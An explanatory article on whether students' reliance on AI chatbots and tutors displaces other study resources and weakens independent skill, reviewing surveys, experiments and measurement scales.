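# Over-reliance on AI tutors: whether chatbots displace other ways of studying and weaken independent skill

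## Chatbots, AI tutors and the argument about skill

The concern about over-reliance on AI in education is that students use chatbots in ways that harm them, above all by making them less able to work unaided. It usually combines two claims. The first is that chatbots displace other ways of studying, such as reading lecture notes or seeing a teaching assistant. The second is that they weaken independent skill, meaning what a student can do without AI, as in a supervised exam. Either claim could be true without the other. A student might stop visiting office hours and learn just as much from a chatbot, or might keep every old study habit and still learn less because the chatbot now does the homework.

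OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and most of the research on students who grew used to it dates from 2024 or later.

### Two kinds of chatbot

A general-purpose chatbot is an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Doubao, that answers questions on any subject and usually gives the full solution to a problem. These systems rarely fail at schoolwork. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, tested the AI Mode in Google's search engine, which completed every homework assignment the testers gave it (*Teens in the AI Era*, 2026).

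An AI tutor is a chatbot built or instructed to teach. If a pupil types in 3x + 5 = 20, a general-purpose chatbot will typically give the steps and the answer, x = 5. An AI tutor is supposed to ask what the pupil could do to both sides to get rid of the 5, wait for an attempt, and respond to it. Khanmigo, from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, is a well-known example.

A chatbot and an AI tutor can use the same underlying technology. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a tutoring setting inside ChatGPT that runs on "custom system instructions", a standing text that steers the same model towards hints, guiding questions and quizzes. A student can switch the setting off in the middle of a conversation. OpenAI accepted that building it this way would lead to some inconsistent behaviour, and its help pages still warn that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer. A student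 can also ask an ordinary chatbot to set a practice quiz and hold back the solutions.

Since August 2026, the line between chatbots and AI tutors has been even harder to draw for teenagers. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically moves users it knows or estimates to be under 18 into a separate version of ChatGPT. This version can redirect teenagers to study mode if they appear to be taking a shortcut through an assignment. A study of 15-year-olds using ChatGPT in 2024 therefore examined a somewhat different product from the one a 15-year-old gets by default today.

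Research results about one kind of chatbot do not carry over to the other. If pupils who get full solutions from ChatGPT do badly on a later test, that tells us little about pupils who get only hints. In its *Digital Education Outlook*, the OECD (2026), the intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reads the early evidence as pointing in opposite directions for the two. Students with general-purpose tools turn in better work, but in several studies the advantage vanished or reversed in exams without the tools. Tools designed for teaching tended to show lasting gains.

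Good results from AI tutors are weak reassurance about most students, because most do not use tutors. Common Sense Media found that among American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 68% use multi-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and 14% use tutors such as Khanmigo. An experiment can also keep participants on the tutor for an hour, whereas students at home can open another browser tab and get the answer.

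### What students used before

The older resources differ a good deal in how much work they leave to the student.

- **Lecture notes and course materials** record what the teacher thought important. Students who take their own notes have already done some selecting and rephrasing.
- **Textbooks and assigned readings** give the long version, and the reader has to find the relevant part.
- **Web search** returns pages that the student must choose between and piece together, though search engines now often put an AI-written summary on top.
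- **Classmates** explain, compare answers and sometimes just hand them over.
- **Course forums** are online boards where students post questions for classmates and staff. A reply may take hours, and everyone on the course can read it.
- **Office hours** are set times when a lecturer or teaching assistant sees students who come with questions.
- **Human tutors** give individual help, usually for a fee.

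A chatbot can also replace a student's unaided practice, such as attempting the problem set, drafting the essay and getting stuck, as easily as it can replace a textbook. Much of the worry about skill is about losing this practice.

Researchers do not always mean the same thing by "traditional" study. The main British survey of students' AI use counts webpages, textbooks, lecture notes and course materials as traditional sources, but leaves out help from people. Common Sense Media asked about people as well. When American teenagers get stuck on schoolwork, 26% say they first ask a teacher or parent, 25% try to work it out alone and 14% ask a friend. Another 12% start with a web search that includes an AI summary, 10% with a search that does not, and 10% with an AI app. A majority of teenagers use AI for schoolwork, but only a small minority say they turn to it first.

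### How many students use AI, and for what

That British survey comes from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. In December 2025 the polling company Savanta put its questions to 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, report that 95% had used AI for some purpose that academic year, against 92% a year earlier and 66% in the 2024 edition. For assessed work the figure was 94%. It had been 53% in 2024 and 88% in 2025 according to Freeman (2025), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2025*, who called a change of that size within 12 months "almost unheard of". The uses vary widely:

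| Have ever used AI in preparing assessed work to … | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| explain concepts | 36% | 58% | 61% |
| summarise a relevant article | 24% | 47% | 49% |
| suggest ideas for research | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| structure their thoughts | not asked | 39% | 39% |
| search the internet | not asked | not asked | 36% |
| generate text, then edit it before including it | 13% | 25% | 25% |
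| generate text, then edit it with a digital tool | 5% | 18% | 17% |
| make visual aids, audio or other media | not asked | not asked | 13% |
| supply text that goes directly into the work | 3% | 8% | 12% |

Most of the growth came between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and most rows have barely changed since. The exception is the use closest to having AI write the assignment. It is still the rarest, but it has quadrupled in two years.

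The trend calls for some caution. UCAS, the British university admissions service, did the polling for 2024 and Savanta took over afterwards, so the large jump coincides with a change of pollster. The list of options has also grown, and anyone who ticks at least one counts towards the 94%. Kortext, a company that sells AI study software to universities, sponsors the series. The broad picture still holds, because the jump is far larger than these factors would normally produce and American surveys also show widespread use.

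The bigger limitation is that a "have you ever" question shows how many students have used AI but gives very little information about how much they depend on it. The 94% would include a student who once asked ChatGPT to explain a p-value as well as one who has not written a paragraph alone since the first year.

Students' reasons for using AI are mostly practical. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 47% are drawn to it because it improves the quality of their work and 45% because it saves time, while 38% cite instant support and 28% cite support outside normal study hours. Students are about evenly divided on whether it helps them learn, with 19% saying they are more likely to use AI because they learn more with it and 20% saying they are less likely to because they learn more without it.

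The newest American figure for school-age students comes from Common Sense Media, which surveyed 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2026 and found that 70% use AI for schoolwork. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey in autumn 2025, found that 54% had ever used chatbots for schoolwork. Some of that gap is probably growth and some is wording, because Common Sense Media asked about all kinds of AI tools, including writing assistants and image generators. McClain and colleagues also asked how much of their schoolwork teenagers do with help from chatbots, which is more useful to know. Of the teenagers surveyed, 10% said all or most of it, 21% said some and 23% said a little.

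The meaning of "help" varies as much among teenagers as among undergraduates. Of the AI users in Common Sense Media's sample, 43% check their finished answers with AI, 40% ask it for feedback on an answer they wrote first, and 25% use an answer from AI unchanged. These groups overlap because respondents could choose several options, and the same teenager may well use AI to check their own work in one subject and copy its answers in another.

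### The argument

The case for worry is easiest to examine as a chain of four premises and a conclusion.

1. Students use AI heavily for their studies.
2. This use replaces other resources and the students' own practice.
3. What it replaces was building skill.
4. AI use does not build that skill instead.

Therefore students' independent skill falls.

Every step of this argument after the first can reasonably be challenged. Students may use AI alongside their other studying, asking it to explain lecture notes that they still read. The study habits they gave up may have been worth little, since a student who used to copy a friend's homework loses nothing by copying a chatbot's instead. Or a patient explanation at eleven at night may teach more than a textbook chapter that the student would not have finished.

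The fourth premise is usually stated a little too loosely. AI may teach students something and their skill may still fall, if it teaches them less than the practice it replaced. The effect also depends on how students use the time they save. One undergraduate told HEPI's pollsters that AI summaries of dense readings left more time for critical analysis, and that student may have learned more overall. Another was glad to spend less time on textbooks and have a better social life, but has probably learned less.

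Even that first student's comment is disputed. Stephenson and Armstrong's online summary of the survey sets the comment, about dense readings, beside a blunter one: "I'm not using my brain at all." One reader's colleague thought the first sounded like a fancy version of the second. The same disagreement is central to the wider debate. Whether summarising a hard article is tedious preparation for the real work, or the work that teaches a student to read hard articles, depends on what the course is meant to teach.

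People who argue that chatbots weaken independent skill mainly point to the role of effort in learning. OECD's *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026) gives the standard version of the argument, which is that learning depends on "productive struggle", or working at something one cannot yet do, and that a tool that removes the struggle can improve homework while making understanding shallower.

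Each link in the argument needs different evidence. Surveys and chat logs can show how heavily students use AI. To show replacement, researchers also need to know how much students used forums, office hours or readings before AI, or how much similar students without AI use them now, because a high rate of chatbot use doesn't show what students have dropped. Research on practice, reading and help-seeking that predates chatbots can address whether the old habits built skill. To find out what AI use teaches, researchers have to test students after taking the AI away.

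Students' own opinions are a poor substitute for that last kind of test. In a survey by the American research organisation RAND, 70% of college students said that AI use may be harming their critical thinking. Heather Schwartz, who co-directs RAND's youth panel, told Education Week (2026) that students' belief doesn't prove the harm, but that a handful of studies do suggest AI works as a crutch. People also judge themselves kindly, and when Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed undergraduates at Dartmouth College and across the United States between June and September 2026 for *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, the students reported far more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves.

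A drop in exam results would not by itself show that chatbots weaken students' skills, since changes in teaching, attendance or the exam itself could also have caused it.

### How researchers separate cause from coincidence

Comparing students who use AI with students who don't is easy but mostly uninformative. Students may turn to AI because they are struggling, in which case AI users will have lower marks even if AI does no harm. Or the keenest students may adopt it first, which would make it look more helpful than it is.

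A **randomised experiment** avoids this problem by choosing at random who gets the AI. The two groups are then alike on average in ability, motivation and everything else, so any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from what the groups were given. *One Click Away* reports a two-year experiment of this kind, which Oreopoulos and Low ran in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly assigned students used Khan Academy's mathematics exercises with Khanmigo, which the researchers had configured to coach rather than give answers.

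Researchers often cannot use a lottery to decide who gets a chatbot, because students already have one on their phones. They can instead make a before-and-after comparison with a control group, which economists call **difference-in-differences**. Suppose one course begins to allow chatbots and its average exam mark falls from 70 to 66. In a similar course that still bans them, the average falls from 68 to 67 over the same period. The first course lost 4 marks but would probably have lost 1 anyway, so the estimated effect of allowing chatbots is a loss of 3. This assumes that without chatbots the average marks in both courses would have changed by the same amount. If the first course also changed its lecturer that year, researchers could not use this method to separate the lecturer's effect from the chatbot's.

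Studies use different tests, so researchers convert their results into **standard deviations** (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread within a group. On a test with an average of 60 marks and an SD of 10, about two-thirds of students score between 50 and 70. An effect of 0.2 SD on that test is worth 2 marks, enough to lift a student from the exact middle of the class to above about 58% of it. On a test with an SD of 15, the same effect would be worth 3 marks. A minus sign means the students with AI did worse.

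The effect in Tennessee was small by this measure. Oreopoulos and Low found that assignment to the programme raised mathematics scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, which is less than one mark on the 10-point scale above. Their results imply an effect of 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. The chatbot may have contributed little even to these gains, because they resemble what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI, and the median student sent Khanmigo a message on only a third of the days they practised.

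## What over-reliance and displacement mean

An effect in standard deviations measures how much a group's scores changed. Saying that a student relies on AI too much is a different kind of claim because it requires a standard for "too much." Researchers have not agreed on one, and they use "over-reliance" for at least three different problems. Displacement also needs a careful definition.

### Three meanings of over-reliance

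A pupil who pastes ten quadratic equations into a chatbot and copies out the solutions can over-rely on it in two ways. If one solution is wrong, the pupil has accepted an error. Even when the solutions are right, the pupil has skipped the factorising practice the exercise was meant to provide, using AI where their own effort was the point of the task. If the same pupil cannot begin a quadratic in the exam hall, the problem is dependence, which means being unable to work without AI.

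One meaning of over-reliance, accepting a machine's errors, comes from research on automation. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces it to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 called relying too much on a machine "misuse" and relying on it too little "disuse". Researchers who study AI advice still consider both faults. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A student who ignored every suggestion would never accept an error, but would also lose the good suggestions.

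Knowing the subject only partly protects people from accepting wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment on tutoring decisions in which some participants saw a label suggested by an AI. When the label was wrong, tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time and members of the online panel Prolific about 76%. Participants who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on those questions. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) cites a survey by Mujeeb and colleagues of 156 students in Pakistan, 35% of whom said they accepted AI suggestions for their academic English without critical evaluation.

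More accurate models reduce the problem of uncaught mistakes, even if students become less vigilant. Suppose an older chatbot gets 10 questions in 100 wrong and a student catches 2 of the mistakes, leaving 8. A newer chatbot gets 2 wrong, and the student, who has stopped checking, catches neither. The finished work now contains 2 mistakes instead of 8.

Accuracy does not prevent pupils from skipping practice or becoming dependent on a chatbot, and may make both more likely. When the chatbot rarely makes mistakes, a pupil has few wrong answers to catch and no part of the work left to do alone.

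Outside education, researchers can often combine these meanings without causing problems. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives a typical definition that covers both accepting wrong output and inappropriately delegating a decision. For a doctor the two usually coincide, because the diagnosis is what matters. Homework is different because the teacher already knows the roots of the ten equations, and apart from the mark, correct solutions are worth little to a pupil who did not work them out.

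Dependence can come from losing a skill or from never building it. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites research by Budzyń and colleagues suggesting that doctors who perform endoscopies can get worse at diagnosing unaided after repeatedly deferring to AI. Researchers can compare those doctors with their own earlier performance, but a 14-year-old who has always had a chatbot has no such record, so they must compare that pupil with others.

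To call heavy reliance on AI over-reliance, one has to specify the harm it does. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, estimated how much of a programming task 40 freelance developers had handed to AI. Developers who handed over more of the task generally understood the resulting code less well. But one group relied on AI moderately or heavily and still understood the code, apparently because they had used it to learn about tasks that were new to them. Padmakumar and colleagues conclude that the appropriate level of reliance depends on the user's goal.

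### Help that teaches and help that finishes the job

In the 1980s, the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall, who studied how children seek help, distinguished between instrumental and executive help-seeking. Instrumental help-seeking means asking in order to learn how to do a task, while executive help-seeking means asking so that the task gets done. "Why does the inequality sign flip when I divide by a negative number?" is instrumental, and "What's the answer to question 4?" is executive.

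Ko and Stephens-Martinez (2024) explain in *The Trees in the Forest* that instrumental help usually reduces the need for help later, whereas executive help gets the work done without necessarily improving learning. They cite a meta-analysis by Fong and colleagues, which found that only instrumental help was associated with better academic performance. This is a correlation, and able students may simply ask better questions.

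The wording of a request also doesn't reliably show its purpose. A student who asks for a full worked solution may study it line by line, and one who asks for a hint may keep asking until the chatbot gives the answer.

Students also don't fall into two fixed types. Ko and Stephens-Martinez followed 597 computing students at Duke University across several courses. How often a student asked for help stayed fairly consistent from course to course, but the kind of help the student sought in office hours varied. The study didn't use Nelson-Le Gall's categories, but its finding makes it plausible that circumstances push people towards executive requests. Students told a committee at MIT (2026) that they were most tempted to hand their thinking to AI when they feared missing a deadline.

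Researchers observed executive help-seeking closely in older tutoring software. Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger studied pupils using a geometry program that offered hints in stages, from a general nudge to a last hint that more or less stated the answer. Many pupils clicked straight through to the last hint, which researchers came to call help abuse. Ryan Baker and colleagues later grouped this with rapid guessing as "gaming the system". In 2004 they reported that pupils who often gamed the software scored lower on a later test than pupils with the same prior knowledge who never did, though the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as motivation. Pupils found this shortcut even in programs built to teach, and a general-purpose chatbot can give them the answer without any hints to click through.

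Chatbots may also lead students to ask for help without first deciding whether they need it. Karabenick and Dembo's standard account of help-seeking, which Ko and Stephens-Martinez summarise, has eight stages. In the early ones a student notices a problem, judges whether it needs help and decides whether to ask. A student who has to walk to an office for help has time to make that judgement, and sometimes solves the problem on the way. A student with a chatbot open in another tab can often ask in less time than it takes to decide whether to.

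### Offloading, laziness and surrender

Cognitive offloading means using a physical action to reduce the mental work a task demands, and it is broader than help-seeking because it covers aids other than people and tasks outside school. Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert set out the idea in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), with examples such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment.

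Offloading is a neutral term, and a shopping list is a sensible example of it. But people decide whether to offload partly by judging their own ability, and they can misjudge it, according to *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, a Neuroscience News summary of the paper. A student who underrates her own algebra may give a chatbot problems she could have solved. Risko told Technology Networks in 2016 that there was little research yet on how years of offloading affect people.

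Newer terms are meant to mark the point at which offloading becomes harmful. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024) use "metacognitive laziness" to mean depending on AI for metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. This includes planning the work, noticing confusion and judging whether a draft is any good. The term distinguishes this dependence from other offloading, since a student can leave the spelling to AI and still direct the essay, or write every word and let ChatGPT decide what needs fixing.

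The evidence for "metacognitive laziness" is limited. Fan and colleagues gave 117 university students a writing task with help from ChatGPT, a human expert, a set of writing checklists, or nothing. The ChatGPT group improved their essays most, but while revising they did less evaluating and planning than students with the expert or the checklists. All four groups did equally well on tests of what they had learned and could transfer to a new topic, so the ChatGPT group showed no learning deficit compared with the others. Fan and colleagues still treat this result as support for their worry, because better essays had not brought better learning. They acknowledge that they had no mature measure of metacognitive laziness.

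Carrigan (2026), in *Generative AI and metacognitive laziness*, doubts the experiment's design but finds the concept useful, while the education blogger Stephen Downes dismissed it as vague and unmeasurable. Dizon, Mendoza and colleagues have since developed a questionnaire for it, which AlphaGalileo's *Metacognitive Laziness and Artificial Intelligence* announced. "Laziness" seems the wrong word for what the 2024 experiment recorded, because a student who skips an evaluation that ChatGPT has just done may be sensibly saving effort.

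Shaw and Nave, researchers at the Wharton business school, introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for when a person stops reasoning about a question and adopts an AI's output as their own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, in which a person delegates a defined task, such as doing a sum or finding a route, but keeps control of the reasoning.

Their first experiment used seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. People are tempted to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About two-thirds of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the tempting wrong answer on roughly half the puzzles.

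| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and accurate | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

When the chatbot was wrong, participants who consulted it followed its advice about four times in five. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%.

The fall to 31.5% shows that people with a faulty chatbot can do worse than people with none. But some studies judge reliance by whether a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, a measure that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. By that measure, the chatbot did no harm overall. The group with it averaged about 51%, slightly more than the group without it, even though half the chatbot's answers were rigged to be wrong. ChatGPT ordinarily gets far more than half of such puzzles right,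 so following it is often reasonable, and Shaw and Nave themselves write that surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their experiment is about whether people accept errors, and they did not set out to test whether people who surrender become worse at puzzles.

The phrase has still spread quickly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses it to interpret records of students' mathematics practice. Among programmers, *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) credits Storey with describing a similar pattern. In *Cognitive Surrender*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) distinguishes offloading from surrender by ownership, since a person who offloads still owns the answer.

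MIT's committee uses "cognitive surrender" more loosely, for students who "fall back on AI at the first hint of struggle". This is a different habit from the one Shaw and Nave measured, because a student could turn to AI at the first difficulty and then check its answer carefully, or struggle for an hour and then copy the answer unread. Headlines such as The Straits Times' *An MIT report warns AI is causing ‘cognitive surrender’* (2026) therefore use the phrase in a broader sense than Shaw and Nave do.

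### What the chatbot replaced

MIT's report also states that reliance on chatbots displaces study groups and reduces contact between students and instructors. Displacement is the difference between how much students use a resource now and how much they would have used it without AI.

To see what the comparison requires, imagine a class whose students ask a chatbot 100 questions in a week. Suppose we could know that, without the chatbot, they would have taken 30 of those questions to classmates, 10 to teaching staff and 25 to a web search, and would have asked nobody about the other 35. Suppose also that they still take some questions to classmates, some to staff and some to a web search.

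| Where the question would have gone | Diverted to the chatbot | Still asked there | Fall in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classmates | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Teaching staff | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Web search | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| Nobody | 35 | – | – |

Of the 100 questions in the chatbot's log, 30 would otherwise have gone to classmates, 10 to staff and 25 to web search. The chatbot therefore replaced a person for 40 questions, and a person or web search for 65. Treating all 100 as questions students would have asked people overstates the displacement of people by a factor of 2.5.

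The last column depends on how much students used each source to begin with. Staff lost the fewest questions, but few students had asked them any, so the loss was half of what they used to get. A teaching assistant could correctly report a sharp drop in questions at office hours even though most chatbot use didn't replace office hours.

The 35 questions that would have gone to nobody are the hardest to interpret. Ko and Stephens-Martinez also describe Makara and Karabenick's model, which links students' use of a resource to how easily they can reach it and how well it matches the help they want. A chatbot is always available, so students will ask it things they would never have asked in class. Its answer is extra help that displaces nothing if the student would otherwise have given up, but it displaces practice if the student would have worked the problem out alone, and the chat log looks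 the same in both cases.

Time spent with a chatbot doesn't measure how much other studying it has displaced. Suppose three students each used to study for 10 hours a week. Ana now spends 3 of those hours with a chatbot and 3 fewer on textbooks and her study group, so she has switched resources. Ben finishes all his work in 7 hours, including 1 with the chatbot, and takes the other 3 off. Chloe keeps her old 10 hours and adds 1 with the chatbot, which she uses to quiz herself on her lecture notes. A survey of hours spent with AI would rank Ana as the heaviest user and give Ben and Chloe the same score, but Ben has dropped 4 hours of his former studying, Ana 3 and Chloe none. If the quizzes lead Chloe to go back to her notes more often, AI is a complement to them.

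Displacement began before chatbots and can be welcome. DeOrio and Keefer (cited by Ko and Stephens-Martinez) found that when automatic marking software gave computing students more transparent feedback, demand for office hours fell and students who still needed to see a person waited less.

### Displacement without over-reliance, and the reverse

A student who replaces office hours with a chatbot and does just as well in a closed-book exam has not over-relied on AI, at least if exam skill is the standard. But the switch may still cause losses that a test of independent skill would not detect. The lecturer may not find out that half the class misunderstood a lecture, and the student may have no member of staff who knows her well enough to write a reference.

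The reverse can happen to a student whose study habits look good. He attends lectures, does the reading, posts on the forum and meets his study group every week, but he does not start an essay until a chatbot has given him an outline. Records of his use of the older resources would look normal, because the chatbot has replaced only the few uncomfortable minutes he used to spend working out what he thought. Someone would have to set him an essay without the chatbot to find out whether he is unable to start or just reluctant.

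Many students had little outside help for a chatbot to displace. Ko and Stephens-Martinez report that, in forum and office-hour records from Duke's introductory programming course for 2020 to 2023, the most common number of forum threads a student started was zero, as was the most common number of office-hour visits. ChatGPT cannot displace a private tutor or study group that a student never had. Comparing such a student's chatbot with an attentive human tutor would be unfair, because her alternative was to puzzle over the problem alone or leave it blank. She can still over-rely on AI if puzzling alone was teaching her something.

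Dependence on AI does not always count as harm. A student with dyslexia who has AI read his history texts aloud may struggle to finish them without it, but he depends on it much as other people depend on glasses. If the course is meant to teach him to weigh historical evidence, he can do all of that work by listening. His dependence would count as harm if the lesson were meant to improve his reading, because the software would replace the practice. It would also count as harm if he asked for a summary instead of the full text, because the AI would then choose which evidence he weighs.

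### The calculator comparison

People who think the worry is overblown often point to the pocket calculator. Adults once feared that it would ruin children's arithmetic, but schools adopted it and children still learned mathematics. The evidence gives this argument some support. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart, who combined 79 research reports in 1986, found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally improved average students' pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, when American children are about nine or ten and many are still learning the basic operations. In that grade, sustained calculator use appeared to hinder basic skills.

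A chatbot can take over much more of a task than a calculator can. Suppose a shop cuts the price of an £80 coat by 25% and later raises the new price by 25%. A pupil with a calculator still has to realise that the second 25% applies to £60 before the calculator can help her reach £75. Deciding what to calculate is the skill a percentages exercise is meant to teach, and a pupil with a chatbot can skip it by photographing the question.

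It is better to compare ways of using a chatbot. A student who asks one to format a bibliography is using it like a calculator, and few people would mind losing that skill. *With a Thermomix You Lose the Ability to Cook* (2026) draws an analogy with a kitchen machine that can chop, weigh and cook. Someone who has it chop the onions is still cooking. The paper's concern is with students who hand over the entire task, like a cook who only follows the machine's prompts.

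Students can give up many skills without over-relying on AI. Most people no longer use log tables or memorise telephone numbers, and they are no worse for it. But a student may need a skill that has little use on its own in order to do something else. To factorise x² + 7x + 12, a pupil has to notice that 3 and 4 multiply to 12 and add up to 7. A calculator can confirm either fact, but a pupil who doesn't know her tables will not think of trying 3 and 4. *Preparing Students for AI-Powered Materials Discovery* (2026) similarly says that offloading helps when it frees effort for higher-level reasoning, and harms when students stop practising the reasoning they are supposed to learn.

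Students who have AI do the drafting don't always put the effort they save into a higher skill and become the editors that optimists expect. In a study by Radtke and Rummel, cited in *With a Thermomix You Lose the Ability to Cook*, novice writers who received AI-written texts often revised them only superficially, and put in less mental effort than when they revised their own drafts.

Schools could decide when to allow calculators, teach arithmetic first and hold some exams without them. Pupils often decide alone when to use a chatbot, before they know which parts of the subject will matter later.

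## How reliance is measured

Students make most decisions about using chatbots in private, so researchers usually learn about these decisions by asking them. The questions differ so much that the same student can appear heavily reliant in one questionnaire and quite independent in another.

### Frequency questions

The simplest measure is how often students say they use AI, but "frequently" means different things to different people. *Understanding University Students' Use of Generative AI* (2025) reports that 86% of students used AI "occasionally, frequently, or very frequently", which groups light users with heavy ones. The survey's question about hours is more useful. About 70% of students used AI for more than an hour a week.

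In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, and defined each term for how often students used AI. They found that 23.7% used AI rarely (a few times a semester), 22.1% occasionally (a few times a month), 26.2% frequently (a few times a week) and 10.7% very frequently (daily or almost daily). The share of Middlebury students who count as "AI users" is therefore 83%, 59%, 37% or 11%, depending on the minimum frequency required.

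The threshold for counting a student as an AI user also affects comparisons between students. When Contractor and Reyes counted any use, 87.1% of students with below-median first-year grades were users, compared with 80.8% of the rest, a difference that could have been due to chance. When they counted only students who used AI at least occasionally, the figures were 68.5% and 54.1%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

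Students answer these questions fairly consistently. A student-run survey at Middlebury a few months later used different wording and found 85.2% using AI, close to the earlier 82.7%. But students who understate their use in one survey may well do so in the next. Frequency also doesn't show what the AI did. Indexes built from such questions, like the one that accompanies the OECD's PISA tests of 15-year-olds, have the same weakness.

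### The reliance types scale

On an agreement scale, students rate how far they agree with a list of statements. Researchers average the ratings for several statements on the same theme, because students can misread a single one. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (Hossain and Nawmi, 2026) introduces the Generative AI Reliance Types Scale, which has 20 statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The scale distinguishes four types of reliance by how much of the writing a student hands over and how much control the student keeps over the thinking.

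| Type of reliance | What the student does | Sample statement | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic: deliberate use | plans when and why to use AI | "I set clear objectives for using generative AI tools before each writing session." | 3.54 |
| Strategic: critical evaluation | checks what the AI produces | "I verify facts in text produced by generative AI tools against authoritative sources." | 5.11 |
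| Instrumental | hands over limited jobs to save time | "I use generative AI tools to rephrase or clarify complex sentences in my drafts." | 3.92 |
| Dependent | hands over much of the work and accepts the result | "I incorporate suggestions from generative AI tools into my drafts with minimal revision." | 2.64 |
| Dialogic | develops ideas in a back-and-forth | "I use generative AI tools as brainstorming partners to explore new ideas or perspectives." | 4.29 |

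In research on help-seeking, "instrumental" means asking for help in order to learn. On this scale, however, a student scores as instrumental by having AI summarize a long source, which may be a way to avoid reading it.

Hossain and Nawmi derived the types from earlier research on writing, metacognition and AI literacy, then drafted 25 statements and dropped five after three faculty experts reviewed them. They gave the scale to 382 undergraduates at a racially diverse American university and used factor analysis, which checks whether students' answers cluster in the way a theory predicts. The answers fitted five clusters much better than four. Planning AI use and checking its output had a correlation of only 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, which suggests that strategic reliance is not a single habit. Hou and colleagues had found a similar split between planning and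 checking in Singapore, using an earlier scale for group problem-solving.

How carefully students said they checked AI's work was almost unrelated to how dependent they were on AI, with a correlation of −0.09. Hossain and Nawmi take this as a sign that checking and dependence are opposites, but opposites would have a strong negative correlation.

The dependent score also combines the three meanings of over-reliance. Of its four statements, one covers accepting errors (the student rarely questions the AI's accuracy), another covers skipping practice (the student accepts the AI's text even for sections they could have written), and a third covers dependence (the student feels uneasy starting a writing task without consulting AI first). Students who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, so averaging them is statistically reasonable, but a teacher can't tell from a high score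 which problem a student has.

Hossain and Nawmi compared the scores only with other things students said about themselves. For instance, students with high dependent scores felt more capable when writing with AI, but this doesn't show how well they write without it. The researchers had no chat logs or independently marked essays, and they list both as future work. Only 17 of the 382 students scored highest on dependence, either because it is rare or because few students will admit to it.

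### What interviews add

Hossain and Nawmi interviewed 14 of the students, chosen to include high, middle and low scorers, to see whether their scores matched what they did. The interviewer asked each student to describe a recent assignment and to say where they drew the line between helpful use and too much reliance. Students also chose whether AI was more like a thinking partner, a productivity tool or a crutch.

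The 14 students' accounts suggest that they draw the line on over-reliance in different places. Tyler (the names are pseudonyms) called AI "a last resort", so what mattered to him was trying alone first. Destiny used to give AI almost all her assignments and judged this by whether she was learning. She stopped when she realised she "wasn't learning anything". Sandra asked AI questions when she was stumped and thought of it as a partner. All 14 described several kinds of reliance, depending on the task, so the types describe ways of using AI better than they describe students.

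The interviews also revealed two weaknesses in the questionnaire. Seven students described handing work over entirely to AI, but all seven described it as something they used to do. They may have stopped, or they may find a past habit easier to admit than a current one. Another student had cut back on AI after a disputed accusation of misconduct, and that kind of fear can look like self-discipline on a questionnaire.

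Interviews can also uncover reasons for using AI that a scale misses. In *The New Calculator?* (2025), nine of the 26 students interviewed used AI to adjust their writing, and six of those nine were not native English speakers. A student who strongly agrees that she uses AI to rephrase sentences may be coping with a second language rather than avoiding effort.

A few interviews cannot show how common any pattern of reliance is, and interviewers can influence the answers. Hossain and Nawmi's interviewers told students which type of reliance their survey answers indicated and asked whether it fitted. A student who has just been labelled "dependent" has some reason to say they no longer are.

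### Who thinks first

A questionnaire can cover Tyler's rule about trying alone first. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Student Learning* (Manikonda, Si and colleagues, September 2026), a survey of 118 students in AI-related courses at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, separated two kinds of reliance. Cognitive reliance means using AI for mental work such as recalling facts, combining ideas and solving problems. A typical statement is "I rely on GenAI when I need to break down complex problems." Early reliance means going to AI before thinking, searching or asking the instructor, as in "How frequently do you use GenAI before thinking about a problem by yourself?"

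The survey also included the statement "I feel confident in my ability to complete tasks without any use of GenAI." On a four-point scale, students averaged 3.28 for confidence, 2.76 for cognitive reliance and 2.22 for early reliance. Students who used several AI tools were less confident about working without AI than students who used only one.

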